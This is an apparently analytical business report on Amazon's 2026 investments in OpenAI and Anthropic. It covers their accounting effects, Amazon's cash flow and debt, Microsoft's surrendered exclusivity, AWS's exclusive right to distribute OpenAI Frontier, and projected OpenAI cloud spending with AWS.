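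Amazon (2026) attributed the $53.4 billion of non-operating income in its second-quarter results primarily to Anthropic. According to Thrift, the gain mainly reflected price changes in Anthropic's funding rounds. EconoTimes put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in its Series H round, in which Amazon took part.

That income therefore provides almost no information about OpenAI. The word "primarily" allows for other gains, but Amazon bought $13.7 billion of OpenAI shares in the same quarter at the price fixed in February, and a purchase at that price gives no reason to raise the value of the shares it already held.

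The $53.4 billion also excludes about half of Amazon's gain on Anthropic. Amazon estimates the value of the convertible notes each quarter but reports the changes outside net income, under "other comprehensive income". In the second quarter, gains on securities of this type added $42.0 billion after tax to that item, or about $55.7 billion before tax. The notes must account for nearly all of this, since the unrealised gains and losses on Amazon's other debt securities were tiny at the end of March.

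Adding the gains and new purchases to the March figures gives a rough total for the Anthropic investment at the end of June:

- preferred stock: $32.0 billion + $10.0 billion + $53.4 billion = $95.4 billion
- convertible notes: $42.2 billion + $55.7 billion = $97.9 billion

The total is about $193 billion, or somewhat less if part of the $53.4 billion came from elsewhere. Amazon's OpenAI shares were probably valued at $28.7 billion on the same day.

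Now that Anthropic is listed, Amazon can normally value its Anthropic shares at the market price each quarter, and its profit will rise and fall with that price. An OpenAI IPO would have the same effect. In 2022, Amazon reported a net loss of $2.7 billion, despite an operating profit, after the shares it held in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, fell.

### What Amazon can afford

Amazon spends much more on data centres and other equipment than on its investment in OpenAI. It raised its forecast of capital spending for 2026 to about $220 billion, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). In the second quarter alone, it spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment, more than it paid for all its OpenAI shares.

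This spending now exceeds the cash Amazon's business generates. For the 12 months to 30 September, Amazon reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. The difference, $210.7 billion, is what it spent on property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives.

The minus $42.4 billion does not include the OpenAI investment. Amazon reports purchases of private shares on a different line of its cash flow statement, together with acquisitions. It paid the whole $50 billion within those 12 months, so including it gives:

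−$42.4 billion − $50.0 billion = −$92.4 billion

The $10 billion of Anthropic stock would bring the shortfall to $102.4 billion. Anyone using free cash flow to judge whether Amazon can afford its AI strategy should count these investments too, because they used cash as the data centres did.

Amazon borrowed to cover a cash shortfall in the first half of the year. Its operations generated $71.4 billion, but it spent $96.3 billion on property and equipment and $39.8 billion on acquisitions, private shares and similar items, leaving it $64.7 billion short. It took on $64.2 billion of long-term debt, net of repayments. We can't trace which dollar paid for which asset, but Amazon could not have bought the OpenAI shares and built the data centres from its operating cash flow alone.

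Amazon's debt is manageable so far. Interest cost the company $1.3 billion in the second quarter, about 5% of its operating income. At the end of June it held $123.0 billion in cash and marketable securities, nearly six times July's $21.3 billion payment to OpenAI. A larger concern is how long the shortfall lasts. Amazon spent $98.4 billion on property and equipment in the first half of the year, so it would have to spend about $122 billion more in the second half to reach its $220 billion forecast.

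Investors who object to the spending worry that Amazon is building faster than demand will justify. Thrift argued that if AWS's growth slows before customers fill the new data centres, Amazon will be left with heavy depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. Depreciation and similar charges had already risen to $20.0 billion in the second quarter, from $15.2 billion a year earlier. Not all investors shared the worry, and Amazon's shares rose sharply after the second-quarter results. S&P Global Market Intelligence attributed the rise partly to AWS's growth.

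Andy Jassy argues that the spending is already producing sales. In the October results he said Amazon's investment in AWS "is working", citing third-quarter growth of 39%, and projected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. At 40% a year, AWS's sales would rise from the current annual rate of $184 billion to about $361 billion in two years. AWS kept 39% of its third-quarter sales as operating income, after depreciation, so growth on that scale could pay for a great deal of equipment.

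Jassy's argument is stronger for the data centres than for the OpenAI shares. Amazon can rent a data centre to another customer if OpenAI needs less capacity, while the value of the shares depends on OpenAI alone. The forecast depends partly on OpenAI and Anthropic continuing to buy from AWS. If OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon could lose cloud sales and have to write down its OpenAI shares at the same time.

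## How Microsoft's earlier rights limited the deal until April 2026

When Amazon signed in February 2026, AWS could rent computers to OpenAI, but it could not sell customers ordinary access to the models behind ChatGPT because Microsoft held that right exclusively for its Azure cloud. Amazon and OpenAI tried to get around the restriction with a different kind of product, and Microsoft considered suing them over it. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on 27 April, and according to the Financial Times, Amazon agreed to pay the remaining $35 billion only after that.

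### Microsoft's rights when Amazon signed

A business can build OpenAI's models into its own software through an application programming interface (API). A shop's website, for example, can send a customer's question to a model and display the answer. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described OpenAI's API as exclusive to Azure, under a contract running through 2030.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) wrote on 28 October that its exclusivity would last until OpenAI achieved AGI, which an independent panel would have to verify. On Microsoft's earnings call the next day, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the exclusivity would end in 2030 at the latest.

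The October agreement gave OpenAI more freedom to buy computing power than to sell its models. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it offer to supply computing capacity before OpenAI turned to another company. In return, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with AWS six days after the agreement.

Under the agreement, any "API product" that OpenAI developed with another company had to stay on Azure, while a "non-API product" could run on any cloud. The public summary defines neither term. The agreement made an exception for US national security customers, who could use the API on any cloud.

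Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, which let it build them into its own software, such as the Copilot assistant. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, a rate that Quartz (2026) attributes to a CNBC source. Microsoft in turn paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on Azure.

On 27 February, the day Amazon announced its investment, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the announcement changed none of their October terms, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had always covered revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft would therefore receive part of whatever OpenAI earned through AWS.

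However, they changed their description of the exclusivity from "API products" in October to "stateless" APIs in February. *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026) summarised the February wording as making Azure the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's models in general. That summary is too broad, because the word "stateless" left room for the product that Amazon and OpenAI were planning.

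### An order that takes four days

A stateful service keeps a record between requests, while a stateless one handles each request without a record of earlier ones. For example, a furniture wholesaler might use an AI agent to handle an order for 40 chairs. On Monday the agent reads the customer's email, finds only 30 chairs in the warehouse and asks a supplier for the other ten. On Tuesday a manager approves a discount for the delay. On Thursday the supplier replies, and the agent books the delivery and writes to the customer.

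With a stateless API, the model has no record on Thursday of the work it did on Monday. The wholesaler's own software must store the email, the stock count, the discount and the supplier's reply, then send them all to the model again in a single request. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* explains that ordinary chatbots work the same way. They seem to remember a conversation because the model processes all of it again with every new question.

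Amazon and OpenAI planned to sell a "Stateful Runtime Environment" through AWS's Bedrock service. In the example, the environment would store the order, record which of the wholesaler's systems the agent was allowed to use, wait for the manager's approval and resume work when the supplier replied. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that OpenAI justified the environment on technical grounds, arguing that agents doing real work need several tools and human approvals and must be able to continue after an interruption. The same article notes that the environment also served a legal purpose, because it lay outside Microsoft's exclusive right.

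The environment still needs a model to interpret the customer's email on Monday and to decide on Thursday what the supplier's reply means for the delivery. Each time, the environment gathers the relevant records and sends them to the model, which answers without storing anything, so each exchange taken by itself is a stateless request.

Microsoft and OpenAI had addressed this in their February statement. Azure would host any stateless API calls that resulted from a collaboration with another company, and they named Amazon specifically. On that basis, the work on the chair order would be split between the two clouds:

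| Step | What does the work | Cloud under the February statement |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: read the email | Model | Azure |
| Monday: check the warehouse and save the result | Tools and storage | AWS |
| Tuesday: record the manager's approval | Storage | AWS |
| Thursday: interpret the supplier's reply | Model | Azure |
| Thursday: book the delivery | Tools | AWS |

The split between Azure and AWS depended on what counted as an API call. If the test was what the customer bought, OpenAI could argue that an environment for running agents was not an API product, because the customer never sent requests to the model directly. It could perhaps also argue that a model running inside that environment on AWS received no API calls. If the test was what the software did, every use of the model was a stateless request and belonged on Azure, whoever sent it. The public statements do not settle which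 test applied.

Amazon seems to have been aware of the risk. According to Tom's Hardware, it reportedly told its staff not to say that the environment "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it, and to use vaguer phrases such as "powered by" and "integrates with" instead. The forbidden phrases come close to describing an API, so a salesperson who used them could have given Microsoft evidence for its case.

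### The threatened lawsuit

On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. The dispute was over whether AWS could offer Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents, without breaking Microsoft's contract. According to Tanna's summary, Microsoft executives thought the plan was unworkable and would violate the spirit of the agreement, "if not the letter". A person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company would sue if the other two breached the contract.

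Microsoft argued that nobody could build a business system on this scale without relying on stateless calls, TechSpot reported. OpenAI replied that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access, and that OpenAI could develop products with other companies if it did not offer them primarily as APIs.

The two positions are partly compatible. Microsoft was probably right that the environment would need stateless calls, since a model has to read the stored record each time it makes a decision. But the February statement allowed such calls as long as Azure hosted them, so needing them did not by itself make the product a breach. Microsoft's stronger objection would have been that Amazon and OpenAI could not or would not send every call to Azure. Outsiders cannot check this without the full contract and the technical design.

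A breach of "the spirit, if not the letter" of a detailed contract is also a weak basis for a lawsuit between large companies, and the phrase suggests that Microsoft's executives were less certain than the person who threatened to sue. In February, Microsoft had publicly said that its agreements "always contemplated" collaborations like Amazon's. OpenAI could have quoted that in court, although Microsoft could have replied that it welcomed the partnership only within the limits set out in the same statement.

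Microsoft said publicly that it was confident OpenAI understood the importance of meeting its legal obligations, and TechSpot noted that Microsoft did not deny considering a lawsuit. The companies were already negotiating, and Windows Report's *Microsoft reportedly threatens to sue OpenAI and Amazon* described immediate legal action as unlikely.

In a memo to staff sent over the weekend before 13 April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but wrote that it had limited OpenAI's ability to reach companies on the cloud they already used. She wrote that many of them used Bedrock, and described demand since the Amazon announcement as "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026).

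The complaint is plausible, because a company that keeps its data and manages its security on AWS has good reason to prefer a model it can use there. The memo is weaker evidence of how much business OpenAI had lost. The published extracts contain no sales figures, and Dresser was writing to encourage her staff while OpenAI was negotiating an end to the restriction. GeekWire pointed out that AWS had been OpenAI's first cloud partner, in 2015, before Microsoft took over the role.

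Nadella and Sam Altman settled the matter themselves in a series of meetings, according to The Information's *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS*. Microsoft never sued, so no court decided whether a stateful service that calls a stateless model would have broken the contract.

### The amended agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the new terms on 27 April (Microsoft, 2026). The full contract is not public, but their summary is specific enough to compare with the earlier one.

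| Subject | Before 27 April 2026 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds that can offer OpenAI's API | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| New OpenAI products | API products made with partners only on Azure | Azure first, with an exception; any cloud allowed |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032, not exclusive |
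| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until AGI or through 2030, with no cap | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products | None |

The most important change for Amazon was that OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud. The distinction between stateless and stateful services no longer mattered contractually, though it still describes how the software works. In the chair example, the model that reads the email and interprets the supplier's reply could now run on AWS with the rest of the workflow. The wholesaler could also buy plain API access from AWS without the stateful environment.

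The next day, Amazon announced that it would sell OpenAI's models. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said customers had wanted this "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal* reported that GPT-5.4 was available on AWS by the end of the month and that Amazon expected to add the newer GPT-5.5 within weeks.

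OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent firm that analyses the company, took this to mean that either reason is enough, but the literal wording requires both. If Azure could not yet run a new product but Microsoft wanted to add the missing features, OpenAI might have to wait before launching it on AWS. The published terms also do not specify how long Azure's head start lasts, and a delay of six months would affect Amazon far more than a delay of an hour.

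AGI no longer affects OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the old terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI, so both companies had an interest in how the panel applied the definition. The April summary does not mention Microsoft's separate rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which under the October terms would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

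The companies did not publish the cap. The Information put it at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, and Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) passed on the figure. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning:

$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

If the cap counts only payments made since April 2026, and OpenAI's revenue stayed at the $50 billion a year reported in October, OpenAI would reach the cap in 3.8 years and stop paying in early 2030. If revenue grew, it would stop sooner.

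Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies uncapped payments of $135 billion, and therefore revenue of:

$135 billion ÷ 0.20 = $675 billion

The cap would save OpenAI a large amount only if its revenue grew very fast. Revenue would have to average about $145 billion a year from April 2026 to the end of 2030, nearly three times the October rate. At a steady $50 billion a year, OpenAI would owe about $47 billion without the cap, so the cap would save it only $9 billion.

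### Whether Microsoft gave way

In March 2026, Microsoft threatened to defend its exclusivity with OpenAI, but it gave up that exclusivity in April, up to four years and eight months early. According to Bloomberg, customers who wanted OpenAI's models during the first three years of the AI boom had gone to Microsoft instead of Amazon. Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, can now offer those models too.

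Amazon could not offer the ordinary API before 27 April, and Garman's remark shows that its customers had noticed. Directions on Microsoft saw the change as less significant, writing that the amendment seemed to formally approve what was already happening. OpenAI did already have arrangements with AWS and Google Cloud, but the Google arrangement let OpenAI run its own services on Google's computers, which is different from letting Google sell the models.

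Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for ending its own payments to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft now keeps everything it earns from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 April, Nadella stressed that the company can use OpenAI's technology royalty-free until 2032 and plans "to exploit it". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, called the predictability of the revenue share through 2030 "a real positive for us".

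Nadella and Hood were speaking to investors two days after Microsoft gave up a valuable right, so they had a strong incentive to sound pleased. Other figures from the same call partly support their view. Microsoft had more than 20 million paid subscriptions to its main business version of Copilot, and it needs a licence to build OpenAI's models into such products, but not an exclusive one. Azure was growing by 40%, and Hood expected demand to exceed Microsoft's capacity at least through 2026. While Azure is full, Microsoft could not have served some of the customers who move to AWS anyway. Once it has built enough data centres, it will be losing customers it could have served.

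OpenAI also remains a very large customer of Microsoft. According to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the financial year to June 2026, including both Azure services and the revenue share. OpenAI has promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, more than six times the reported cap on revenue sharing. However, Microsoft has to pay for data centres to earn that money, while the revenue share costs it almost nothing.

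Microsoft conceded almost entirely on who may sell OpenAI's models. Whether the rights it kept are worth more than those it gave up depends mainly on OpenAI's growth. If OpenAI's revenue stays near its October level, Microsoft loses little to the cap and no longer risks an early end to the payments. If revenue approaches $675 billion by the end of 2030, Microsoft will have given up most of a very large income as well as its exclusivity.

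Amazon gained under either outcome, but Microsoft may still receive part of what OpenAI earns through AWS. If the revenue share still covers other clouds, as it did in February, Microsoft receives $20 million of every $100 million until the payments reach the cap.

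## What AWS's exclusive right to distribute Frontier covers

AWS is the only outside cloud company that may distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Other clouds can sell OpenAI's models, and customers can buy Frontier from OpenAI itself. AWS may not have started selling Frontier yet, so it has probably earned little from the right.

### The wording, and two common errors

OpenAI and Amazon have not published the contract, so outsiders have to infer the scope of the right from one phrase in the February announcement. The companies wrote that AWS would be "the exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider for OpenAI Frontier", and nearly every word of that phrase limits the right.

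| Words | Likely meaning | What OpenAI can still do |
|---|---|---|
| "exclusive" | No other company may have the same role | Give other companies different roles |
| "third-party" | The limit applies to companies other than OpenAI | Sell Frontier itself |
| "cloud" | The limit applies to cloud providers | Perhaps sell through consultancies or software resellers |
| "distribution" | The right concerns supplying Frontier to customers | Run Frontier on computers rented from any cloud |
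| "OpenAI Frontier" | The right covers one product | Offer its models, ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex on other clouds |

Microsoft's position is the least clear. It is a third party in the ordinary sense, so it presumably cannot sell Frontier to Azure customers. But it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products, and may be able to build Frontier's technology into its own software.

The announcement also leaves out how long the exclusivity lasts and what happens if OpenAI changes Frontier. If OpenAI moved Frontier's main features into ChatGPT Enterprise, its version of ChatGPT for companies, another cloud might be able to sell them without OpenAI breaking its promise to AWS.

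OpenAI uses Azure and Google's cloud as well as AWS, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, though people often mistakenly think the deal made AWS its only outside cloud. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement that even Frontier would stay on Azure.

The companies announced the distribution right on 27 February, a month before Amazon paid its first $15 billion, so it is a mistake to date the right from Amazon's final payment in July. They attached conditions to the later $35 billion but announced none for the distribution right. As far as the public documents show, Amazon received shares for the July payment but no new right to sell anything.

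### What Frontier does for a business

A large company can end up with many agents from different suppliers, each able to see only part of the company's data. Frontier is meant to let the company manage them together. Suppose the furniture wholesaler with the order for 40 chairs now has three agents. Its staff built one to take orders, it bought one from OpenAI to handle returns, and a third, from another software company, chases late payments.

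OpenAI (2026) described four main functions when it launched Frontier on 5 February:

- **Shared context.** Frontier connects customer records, support tickets and internal software. The payments agent can then see that a customer is withholding money because ten chairs arrived broken.
- **Identity and permissions.** Each agent has its own identity and a defined set of powers. The wholesaler could let the returns agent issue refunds but keep it out of the payroll.
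- **A place to work.** Agents can open files, run code and use other software, and they keep memories of earlier tasks.
- **Evaluation.** Managers can check how well the agents perform and correct them.

The wholesaler's administrators would control all this from a single interface. According to *Management for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they can build or import agents, decide which employees may use them, connect data and manage billing. OpenAI also sends engineers to help customers set up the agents.

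OpenAI first offered Frontier to a limited group of customers, including HP, Uber and the insurer State Farm. It said that engineers at one business used to need about four hours to find the cause of each failed hardware test and now needed a few minutes. OpenAI chose the example and did not name the business, so it is weak evidence of what a typical customer would gain.

### Buying from OpenAI or through AWS

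If the wholesaler buys from OpenAI, it deals with OpenAI's sales team, and OpenAI runs the Frontier application on Azure. The agents can run on the wholesaler's own computers, in its existing cloud or on machines that OpenAI provides. Frontier connects to data where they already are, so a wholesaler that keeps its stock database on AWS could leave it there. Part of a record would still leave AWS whenever an agent sent it to a model running elsewhere.

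If the wholesaler buys through AWS, the whole application runs on AWS, according to VentureBeat. The outlet corrected its article on 9 March to fix errors about where customers could get the new services. Its account is hard to reconcile with the joint statement, in which OpenAI and Microsoft said Azure would continue to host Frontier and mentioned no exception for AWS customers. The two companies may have meant only the version OpenAI sells directly, since their sentence about hosting refers to OpenAI's "first party products".

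In February, AWS could not have run every part of Frontier, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI required ordinary model requests to run on Azure. That restriction ended in April.

| | From OpenAI | Through AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the application | OpenAI, on Azure, as announced in February | AWS, according to VentureBeat |
| Who sends the bill | Presumably OpenAI | Presumably AWS, as with other OpenAI products it sells |
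| Where the company's records stay | In its existing systems | Presumably also in its existing systems |
| Where the agents run | On the customer's computers, in its cloud or on OpenAI's machines | Not documented |
| Where the model runs | On Azure under the February terms; possibly elsewhere since April | Not documented; presumably on Bedrock |

### The stateful runtime and its new name

The "Stateful Runtime Environment" that the companies announced in February is a separate product from Frontier. They launched it on 28 April as Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) identified Bedrock Managed Agents as the product announced in February.

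AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI*, describes a combination of OpenAI's models, the Codex harness and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of the task and feeds the results back to it. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and it works with any developer's models. In this product, it supplies the computing environment in which the agents act.

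In the chair order, the parts would work together roughly like this when the supplier replies on Thursday:

1. The harness collects Monday's stock count and Tuesday's discount and passes them to the model with the supplier's message.
2. The model decides that the agent should book the delivery.
3. AWS checks whether this agent's identity allows it to use the booking system.
4. AgentCore runs the code that makes the booking, and AWS logs the action.

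AWS says that both the agent and the model now run inside AWS, which is simpler for customers who want to keep their data with one cloud provider.

OpenAI and Amazon had promised the runtime "in the next few months". It appeared after two months, but only as a limited preview, an early release for selected customers (OpenAI, 2026). In September, Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, still described the harness as an "ongoing engineering project" in an interview with Haranas (2026) for *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*. By 1 December the runtime had reached public preview (OpenAI, 2026), but the companies had not declared it generally available.

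Managed Agents and Frontier both give agents identities and permissions, but Managed Agents runs agents built on OpenAI's models within AWS, while Frontier oversees agents from several suppliers wherever they run. Access to Managed Agents on Bedrock does not include Frontier. The companies used the word "exclusive" only for Frontier, so the public terms do not stop OpenAI from building a runtime similar to Managed Agents with another cloud.

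### What AWS was selling by December 2026

It is unclear whether customers can buy Frontier through AWS. *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026) lists what OpenAI sold through cloud marketplaces in November and does not mention Frontier. *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (Newsroom America, 2026) does not mention it either, although the December OpenAI announcement it summarizes covered most of the partnership. Frontier may still be available through AWS, because OpenAI sells it to large companies through its sales staff and AWS could do the same without a public listing.

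OpenAI's models are much better documented. OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, reached Bedrock in August 2025. The company's most capable models followed after Microsoft gave up its exclusivity.

| Date in 2026 | What became available on AWS |
|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI's models, Codex and Managed Agents, all in limited preview |
| June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex, for all customers |
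| 9 July | GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, Terra and Luna |
| 11 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and a version of Sol for defensive security work, for approved customers |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 November | ChatGPT Enterprise, through AWS Marketplace |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber, Sol and Luna for approved customers' security work |

The dates from July to September come from Amazon's running record of the launches. OpenAI's April announcement already included GPT-5.5, which Stocktwits reported was still weeks away.

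Customers pay the same prices on Bedrock as they would pay OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). ChatGPT Enterprise has the same features and gets new ones at the same time whether a company buys it from OpenAI or through AWS, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*.

There are few figures on use. OpenAI wrote in December that in less than six months its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. It did not give an amount, and fast growth is easier from a small base. Fried (2026) noted in October, in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, that neither company had published how much additional business the arrangement had produced. Both companies' April announcements cite more than 4 million weekly Codex users, but that figure covers all of Codex,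 not only its use on AWS.

OpenAI is also paying to attract some of these customers. In December it offered eligible customers $50,000 each in AWS credits for its security models, up to a total of $25 million, which is enough for 500 customers.

### Whether the exclusivity survived the April contract change

AWS's exclusive right probably remains in force. In April, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud. This removed a restriction in Microsoft's own contract but did not release OpenAI from its promise to Amazon. Foley described the Frontier arrangement in her account of the April change and did not suggest that it had ended. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon appears to have announced a change since.

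OpenAI's later deals fit this reading. On 21 October it announced that Google Cloud would offer its models and Codex (OpenAI, 2026). Haranas reports that Oracle's customers in the United States can buy access to the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Frontier is missing from the published descriptions of both deals, as expected if AWS still had the exclusive right. But Frontier is also missing from the lists of OpenAI products on AWS, so OpenAI may not be selling it through any cloud yet.

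AWS's exclusive right may be compatible with the April rule that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. OpenAI can release Frontier first on Azure and sell it directly, while AWS remains the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute it. The rule could still delay new features for customers who buy through AWS.

### What the right is worth to AWS

The clearest advantage is in billing. Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with AWS in return for discounts. Suppose the wholesaler has promised to spend $3 million this year but expects to need only $2.6 million of services. If it buys $400,000 of eligible OpenAI services through AWS, the purchase counts toward the $3 million. Buying them from OpenAI instead would raise its total spending by $400,000, because it would still owe AWS the full $3 million.

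This already applies to OpenAI's models on Bedrock and to eligible purchases of ChatGPT Enterprise. If AWS sells Frontier on the same terms, no other cloud could make the same offer for it. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, told Haranas that OpenAI sells through the cloud companies partly because customers have committed large budgets to them. Google Cloud and Oracle make similar offers for other OpenAI products, so AWS's advantage is exclusive only for Frontier.

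The right does little to tie customers to AWS, because they can get Frontier directly from OpenAI and use it with agents and data on other clouds. A company that runs everything on Google Cloud would have no technical reason to move to AWS to use it.

AWS also sells alternatives to OpenAI's products. It has more than a hundred models on Bedrock, and its head of sales partnerships, Ruba Borno, said that there "isn't one model to rule them all" (Haranas, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, 2026). On 2 December it added Claude Managed Agents, which combines Anthropic's harness with AWS's security controls and is also in preview (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership*, 2026). AWS can therefore earn money from a customer's agents whether the customer chooses OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes it less dependent on Frontier. But these alternatives also give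 AWS customers another reason not to buy Frontier.

There is a case for valuing the right more highly. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that once every cloud has the best models, the advantage will go to whichever company best handles customers' data, governance and costs. Frontier manages data and governance, so exclusive rights to it could hold their value longer than exclusive rights to a model that OpenAI replaces within months. But AgentCore already gives AWS many of the same controls for agents built on any model.

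Even large sales of Frontier would add little to AWS's revenue. If 1,000 companies each spent $1 million a year on Frontier through AWS, the total would be $1 billion, or about 0.5% of AWS's current annual sales rate of $184 billion. AWS would keep only part of that money after paying OpenAI, though it could also sell those customers storage and computing power for their agents. The right to sell OpenAI's models, which AWS shares with its rivals, is probably worth more than its exclusive right to Frontier, because businesses can use the models in almost any software.

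### The customised models for Amazon's own products

In February the companies also agreed to develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's developers to use in consumer applications, alongside Amazon's Nova models. This agreement is separate from the sale of models to AWS customers on Bedrock. Amazon did not name the applications or give a date.

The outcome of the plan is unclear. Amazon's record of OpenAI launches from April to September does not include a customised model for Amazon's own products, and Newsroom America's summary of the December announcement does not mention one either. Wood said in September that AWS had "partnered with OpenAI on model training", which could refer to this work, but he did not connect it to any Amazon product.

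Amazon uses OpenAI's technology internally. AWS engineers build tools and review code with Codex, and its security teams use the specialised security models to find and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI also sells these products to other companies, whereas the February promise was for models adapted to Amazon's needs, in applications that Amazon's customers would use directly.

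## How much of the money returns to Amazon as cloud revenue

OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion with AWS, almost three times what Amazon paid for its shares. If OpenAI spent the money evenly over the term of the agreement, its payments would reach $50 billion in under three years. They will probably take longer, because AWS has yet to supply much of the computing capacity. The payments are revenue, not profit, since AWS has to pay for the data centres, chips and electricity that OpenAI uses.

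### The flows in both directions

| Payment | Amount | Period | What the payer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to OpenAI | $50 billion | March to July 2026 | 72.7 million OpenAI shares |
| OpenAI to AWS, contract of November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Cloud services, mainly on Nvidia chips |
| OpenAI to AWS, expansion of February 2026 | $100 billion | Eight years | Cloud services, including about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity |
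| AWS to OpenAI | Not public | Since April 2026 | OpenAI products that AWS sells to its customers |

A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and two gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Cloud companies describe very large orders in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run.

Spreading each contract evenly over its term gives OpenAI's average yearly spending:

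$38 billion ÷ 7 years + $100 billion ÷ 8 years = $17.9 billion a year

Amazon's investment can then be compared with the total and with the yearly amount:

$50 billion ÷ $138 billion = 36%

$50 billion ÷ $17.9 billion a year = 2.8 years

The February announcement could also mean that OpenAI will now spend the whole $138 billion over eight years. At that rate, $17.3 billion a year, its spending would match Amazon's $50 billion investment in 2.9 years, so the choice of reading hardly changes the result.

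Earning back the $50 billion in profit would take much longer. At AWS's third-quarter operating margin of 38.7%, the full $138 billion would produce about $53 billion in profit before tax, only slightly more than Amazon invested. The margin on OpenAI's contracts is probably lower. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy told analysts in October that margins on AI services were improving quickly. This suggests that they are still lower than margins on AWS's older services. At a margin of 25%, the profit would be $34.5 billion. Amazon would still own its OpenAI shares at either margin.

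Some of the money also passes through AWS to its suppliers. When OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from AWS, part of its payment covers what AWS paid Nvidia, which is also an OpenAI shareholder. Amazon designs its Trainium chips and pays other companies only to manufacture them, so it should keep a larger share of what OpenAI spends on Trainium.

### Why OpenAI's spending will start slowly

Most of the Trainium capacity is not yet installed, so AWS can't charge for it yet. In its first-quarter results, Amazon wrote that OpenAI's use of it "begins ramping in 2027". The order covers the current Trainium3 chip and its successor, Trainium4, which OpenAI expected AWS to begin delivering in 2027.

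Suppose OpenAI spends the $38 billion evenly from 2026 to 2032. Under the expansion, it spends nothing in 2026, $5 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2028 and $17 billion a year from 2029 to 2033, for a total of $100 billion.

| Year | Spending if even | Total so far | Spending with a slow start | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $17.9 billion | $17.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
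| 2027 | $17.9 billion | $35.9 billion | $10.4 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 2028 | $17.9 billion | $53.8 billion | $15.4 billion | $31.3 billion |
| 2029 | $17.9 billion | $71.7 billion | $22.4 billion | $53.7 billion |

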